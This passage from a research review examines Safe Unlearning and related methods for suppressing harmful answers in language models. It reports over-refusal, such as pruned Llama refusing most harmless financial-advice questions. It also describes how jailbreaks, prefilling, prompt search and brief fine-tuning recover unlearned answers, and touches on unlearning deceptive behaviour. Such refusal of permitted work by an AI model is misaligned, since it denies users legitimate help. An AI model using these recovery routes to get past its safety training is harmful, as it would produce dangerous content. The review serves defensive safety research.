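| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Pruning OLMo after supervised fine-tuning worked largely by making the model refuse more, whereas pruning it after DPO worked almost as well without refusals. This resembles the difference between refusal training and Safe Unlearning, since DPO also penalizes the worse answer directly. But the OLMo stages differ in more than the loss function, and Orgad and colleagues caution that only a more controlled experiment could show whether DPO caused the change.

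Separating harmful generation from general ability also depended on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers could not do it at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but general ability fell significantly. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

### Whether refusal explains the result

Unlearning and pruning both use the gradient of the harmful answers' log probability, so they may act on the same mechanism. But unlearning changes almost every weight slightly, while pruning removes a few weights completely. Orgad and colleagues did not test Safe Unlearning. Their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which both groups studied, also fit the proposed explanation poorly.

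Pruning appeared to work on Mistral when the model could still refuse, but the share of replies with refusals or warnings rose from 40% to 82%. Most of the benefit disappeared when refusals were disabled. The researchers attribute this to Mistral's lack of explicit safety training, but Zhang and colleagues found a strong ripple effect in the same model.

Safe Unlearning may protect Mistral mainly by strengthening refusal, but learning the refusals cannot be enough, because refusal training on the same data was far less effective. RMU and Circuit Breakers also protected Mistral on unseen questions, and neither has a refusal term in its loss as the 2025 version describes it. Without the refusal loss, Mistral produced gibberish, so unlearning can suppress harmful answers without producing a refusal.

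Refusal could still contribute a great deal to the protection. Pruning made Mistral refuse more often without training it on any refusals, and other methods that suppress harmful answers might do the same. Zhang and colleagues did not disable refusals in a model after Safe Unlearning to see whether harmful answers return. Their prefilling attack is only a partial substitute for that experiment, because a model can still refuse after beginning a harmful answer.

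Alternatively, Mistral's harmful answers may depend on weights scattered through the model and mixed with those for other abilities. Pruning would then work poorly, but fine-tuning could still suppress the answers because it can adjust all the weights together. In that case, the ripple effect would not require the compact mechanism found in Llama and Qwen.

The pruning results suggest why protection can spread to harmless requests. After pruning, Llama-3.1 refused 70.1% of a set of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, though often after an apology. Financial advice is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Safe Unlearning's high over-refusal on Llama-3.1 may have a similar cause.

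### Harms that the ripple effect misses

If protection spreads through similarities between answers, it should be weaker where answers have less in common. The 2025 version gives persuasive articles as an example. The authors sampled two answers to a request for bomb-making instructions and found much the same materials and steps in both, whereas two articles disputing the death toll of a genocide made largely different arguments. Unlearning one such article leaves many other ways to argue the same point, which may be why open-ended requests were common among the successful PAIR attacks.

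This limit is hard to explain if a single mechanism produces all harmful output. Hate speech and malware share few steps, yet the effect of pruning transferred from one to the other. Unlearning from a small set of answers may depend more on shared content than pruning does. The two groups also used different requests and judges, which may partly explain why their results differ.

Implicit harms such as bias are also difficult, because a biased answer may contain no dangerous instructions or eager opening, and so has little in common with the answers in the forget set. Other harms depend on policy or context. One company may allow its model to give medical advice that another forbids, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases with 240 questions from AIR-Bench, a benchmark whose risk categories come from government regulations and company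 policies.

### Jailbreaks that bypass the unlearned parameters

Even for harms that unlearning does cover, a jailbreak may produce the answer using parameters that unlearning did not change. Wang and colleagues looked for this in a model trained with Eraser, the earlier unlearning defense based on gradient ascent. They used a similar importance score to compare the parameters active for plain harmful questions with those active for successful jailbreaks. The two sets barely overlapped in the intermediate layers, so the jailbreaks were mostly using parameters that the unlearning had not changed. In later layers, the two sets became more similar.

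This pattern agrees with part of Zhang and colleagues' explanation. It also suggests that a defense works better when it acts where the paths have begun to merge. When Wang and colleagues applied their own method only to the first eleven layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when they changed only the last four layers, and 6.5% when they changed all layers from the intermediate ones onward.

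The parameter analysis covers only jailbreaks that succeeded, which are the ones most likely to have avoided the unlearned parameters. It also leaves out Safe Unlearning, which Wang and colleagues used only as a baseline in their attack tests. The jailbreaks that still work against Safe Unlearning may also avoid the unlearned parameters, but nobody appears to have checked.

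## Tests of whether the knowledge is gone

Saying that a model has unlearned a harmful answer can mean that it doesn't give the answer when asked, that no prompt can make it give the answer, or that the information is no longer in its weights. Ordinary questions test only how the model behaves by default. Jailbreak tests show whether prompts can get the answer out, but only for the attacks tried. Testing whether the information is gone from the weights requires changing the model, usually by fine-tuning it to see whether the answer returns.

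The abstract of the 2025 version describes unlearning as "directly removing harmful knowledge from the model", although nearly all the paper's evidence is about how the model responds to prompts. The paper counts both a racist joke and the steps for making a bomb as harmful knowledge. The steps may or may not be stored in the weights, but a model can make up a joke on the spot, so there may be no stored joke to remove. For jokes, the only useful question is whether the model will still write one.

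### Questions that fail at least once

An attack success rate is an average over prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The 2024 version therefore includes a stricter measure that counts a question as failed if any variant of it draws an unsafe answer. By this measure, 45% of the unseen GPTFuzzer questions still failed on Vicuna-7B after Safe Unlearning, and 70% on Mistral-v0.2.

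On these questions, the 20 jailbreak prompts succeeded against Vicuna 4.4% of the time on average, or about 0.9 successful prompts per question. The questions that failed must therefore have failed on about two prompts each. If the successes had been spread at random, about 59% of questions would have failed at least once. The actual share was lower, which suggests that some questions are harder to protect than others.

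Zhang and colleagues reply that many of the unsafe answers only express agreement and contain no specific steps. If so, an attacker would get usable help less often than these figures suggest. The figures are still evidence against the claim that no prompt works.

Searches have also found prompts that draw correct answers from other unlearned models. *REBEL* (2026) tested an evolutionary search on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Several unlearned models scored near 25% on a subset of these questions, about what random guessing among four options would give, but the search reached success rates of up to 93%. Luck may explain part of this, because eight independent guesses include the right option 90% of the time. A search that stops at the first correct answer would therefore do well even against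 a model that answered at random.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tests a method closer to Safe Unlearning that combines NPO with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. The worst-case recovery rate was 39.6% with reworded questions and 53.6% with jailbreak and extraction prompts. The rates for the paper's own method were 27.8% and 38.4%.

### Perplexity worse than chance

Zhang and colleagues use the perplexity of harmful answers to measure how thoroughly a model has unlearned them. On Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning raised the perplexity of unseen harmful answers from 1.71 to about 589,000. Guessing uniformly would give a perplexity equal to the model's vocabulary size, which is 128,256 tokens, so the unlearned model's perplexity was 4.6 times the chance level. Mistral-v0.3 has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, and its perplexity of 763,000 was about 23 times the chance level.

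A model that had never learned to make a bomb would still predict the instructions far better than chance, because it could predict much of the text from grammar and common phrases alone. To do worse than uniform guessing, a model has to put its probability on other tokens quite consistently. The figures therefore suggest that the trained model actively avoids harmful answers. This is an inference from averages, which a few extreme answers may dominate, and the authors did not test it.

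Once a model's perplexity on harmful answers reaches that of a model that never saw the material, further increases are not evidence of more complete removal. The model may instead be avoiding those answers. Avoidance does not prove that the facts remain, because the model may only need to recognize the style of a harmful answer to avoid it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that makes this precise. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

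I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would follow the same pattern whichever answer was true. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct year is 1948. If training pushes its probability below that of 1949, the model will give the wrong year, but anyone who knows about the training can recover the right one by choosing the year the model avoids.

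### Harmless knowledge that remains

For the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test, in which models are asked harmless questions related to the unlearned answers. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Its instructions included an example in which a request for a guide to spreading malware becomes a question about how to test and distribute a program. After Safe Unlearning, models again answered nearly all of the questions, between 97% and 99%.

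A model that has unlearned a plan for hacking a database can still explain what a VPN does. *SafeLLM* gives a similar example, in which the model describes the medical use of a muscle relaxant after unlearning an answer about using the drug as a poison. Such answers keep the model useful, but they also show that training suppressed a harmful way of combining facts and left many of the facts available.

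*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* objects that much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Removing it would harm work in fields such as medicine and computer security, but a model that keeps this dual-use knowledge may be able to rebuild what it unlearned.

The objection is strongest for technical harms and matters little for hate speech, where the content itself is the harm. Even for a technical harm such as weapons, the hard part may be a specialized detail that general questions never cover.

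### Relearning tests

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods that change a model's weights generally assume that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Relearning tests instead fine-tune the unlearned model on a little related data to see whether the knowledge returns, but fine-tuning can also teach the material again. Some earlier tests counted the training steps or examples a model needed to recover the knowledge, but had no reliable way to tell what count would indicate hidden knowledge.

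Deeb and Roger solved this by using facts that a model cannot work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Because the retraining facts don't reveal the held-out ones, any held-out answers the model recovers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

The test was applied mainly to Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The main results include only runs in which accuracy on other material fell by 5% or less. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

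The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. That is about four-fifths of the way from the guessing score to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

Two further experiments support the design. In the first, the researchers made up birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never seen them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining itself taught it little. In the second, they deliberately built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

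Facts learned only in recent fine-tuning were easier to remove. The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35%, fairly close to guessing, after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Relearning tests that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Deeb and Roger caution that a low recovery rate would not prove removal, because the facts might remain in the model, each hidden in a different place.

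Later tests have covered NPO, the source of Safe Unlearning's loss. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fine-tuning unlearned models on WMDP biology material without the test questions. None of the well-known unlearning methods it compared, including NPO, RMU and Circuit Breakers, prevented relearning after a sufficient search over learning rates. This test does not separate the facts as carefully as Deeb and Roger's, so some of the recovery may be new learning. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, a model unlearned with the NPO-based method returned to 90% of its original level after 290 training steps on at most 50 examples, compared with 820 steps for the paper's own method.

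Researchers disagree about what training data can restore unlearned knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* cites studies in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated data was enough. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unrelated samples did not restore the knowledge, but a small number of related ones restored it fully. Training on biology material also restored unlearned knowledge of computer security, and vice versa.

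That last result resembles the ripple effect in reverse. It suggests that a model that relearns answers about theft might also recover its answers about bombs. A relearning test of Safe Unlearning could check this, but nobody appears to have published one, even though the authors released two trained models in 2024.

A basic test would take little compute. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one for a method that reduces toxic output. It fine-tunes the model on 10 examples from the forget set and, separately, on 1,000 harmless examples from the retain set. The second run is particularly useful because it shows whether a customer could undo the protection by accident.

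Deeb and Roger's stricter design would be hard to apply to Safe Unlearning. Harmful answers often share steps. This overlap helps explain the ripple effect, but it also means that retraining a model on some answers would partly teach it the others, making it difficult to tell recovered knowledge from new learning. Researchers would need to identify and test independent details within the harmful answers.

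Researchers who use fine-tuning to test whether the knowledge is gone would also need to check what the fine-tuning had changed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning raised scores by partly repairing a badly damaged model, without restoring the targeted knowledge. This is less of a concern for Safe Unlearning, which leaves general ability mostly intact, but fine-tuning could also raise attack success by weakening refusals.

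Because Safe Unlearning targets a type of output, work on unlearning behavior may be a better guide to it than work on unlearning facts. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes training QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to stop giving deceptive answers. The training included a term, absent from Safe Unlearning, meant to make the change resist relearning. When the trained model was then fine-tuned on 10 deceptive examples, about 4% of its answers were deceptive. With 25 examples, 83% to 86% were.

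### Fine-tuning after pruning

Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers from their models, then tested whether the models could relearn to give those answers. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored them. An automatic classifier overestimated the recovery, so they had another model rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to a malicious user.

Unpruned models that had the same fine-tuning received a median score of 9. The pruned models received more scores between 1 and 4. Some of their answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of real instructions but no workable details. Others stopped before giving any details, and in one the model condemned an atrocity that the prompt had asked it to praise.

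Thirty examples could not have taught the models the content of answers to such a wide range of requests, so most of the knowledge that returned was probably still in the weights. Pruning may have destroyed the knowledge that did not return, or fine-tuning may have only partly rebuilt the models' ability to use it.

The pruned models could also still recognize harmful requests, but they were worse at telling them apart from harmless ones. Llama-3.1 still labeled nearly all harmful requests as harmful, but it also gave that label to 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. The quality of its explanations of why requests were harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and the quality of Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

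The researchers obtained these results by supplying the start of each reply. Without that help, pruned Llama-3.1 refused every request for an explanation, up from half before pruning. Explaining why a request is dangerous also takes much less technical knowledge than carrying it out, so the fine-tuning result is better evidence that the harmful knowledge survived.

### "Irreversible forgetting" in SafeLLM

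*SafeLLM* claims "targeted and irreversible forgetting". The method finds the tokens that contribute most to a harmful answer and traces them to the layers that influence them most. It then changes weights in those layers, while limiting how much the change affects the model's handling of harmless text.

The tests consist of 8,800 jailbreak queries, another 5,600 with reworded questions, perplexity measurements and two benchmarks of harmless knowledge. They show that the model resists many prompts, but not that the forgetting is irreversible, because none involves fine-tuning. The perplexity results have the same problem as those for Safe Unlearning. One set of unseen harmful answers had a perplexity of 22 million on Vicuna, while guessing uniformly over its vocabulary would give only 32,000. The claim that the forgetting is irreversible needs a relearning test before anyone relies on it,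 since fine-tuning has easily reversed other unlearning methods.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

An alternative to unlearning is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data and train a model from scratch, so that it never sees the material. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical in 2024. The following year, in *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did it for text related to biological threats, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Unlearning methods have shown much weaker resistance, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

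Filtering must happen before pretraining, whereas Safe Unlearning works on an existing model. Filtering also suits specialized technical knowledge better than fraud or hate speech, which a model can produce with ordinary language skills. The dual-use objection applies here too, because a filter that removes dangerous biology may also remove useful biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does not replace training a model to withhold harmful answers.

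### When users cannot change the weights

Many people use language models only through a website or app and cannot change the weights. To prevent misuse by these users, a developer needs the model to resist jailbreak prompts, and it matters little whether the model still contains the information. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, but add that developers tend to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks because it is hard to measure directly. The gap between Vicuna's average attack success rate and its any-variant rate shows how much the result depends on the measure used.

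*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points out that relearning also threatens models with private weights if customers can fine-tune them. A company could screen the customers' data or repeat Safe Unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, since the training takes little compute. Nobody appears to have tested whether repeating it would restore the protection without damaging what the customer had taught the model.

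The weights of all the models in the published tests of Safe Unlearning were publicly available before the method was applied, so an attacker could download the original. Resistance to relearning would matter for a new model whose developer applied the method before releasing the weights, because no unprotected copy would be available.
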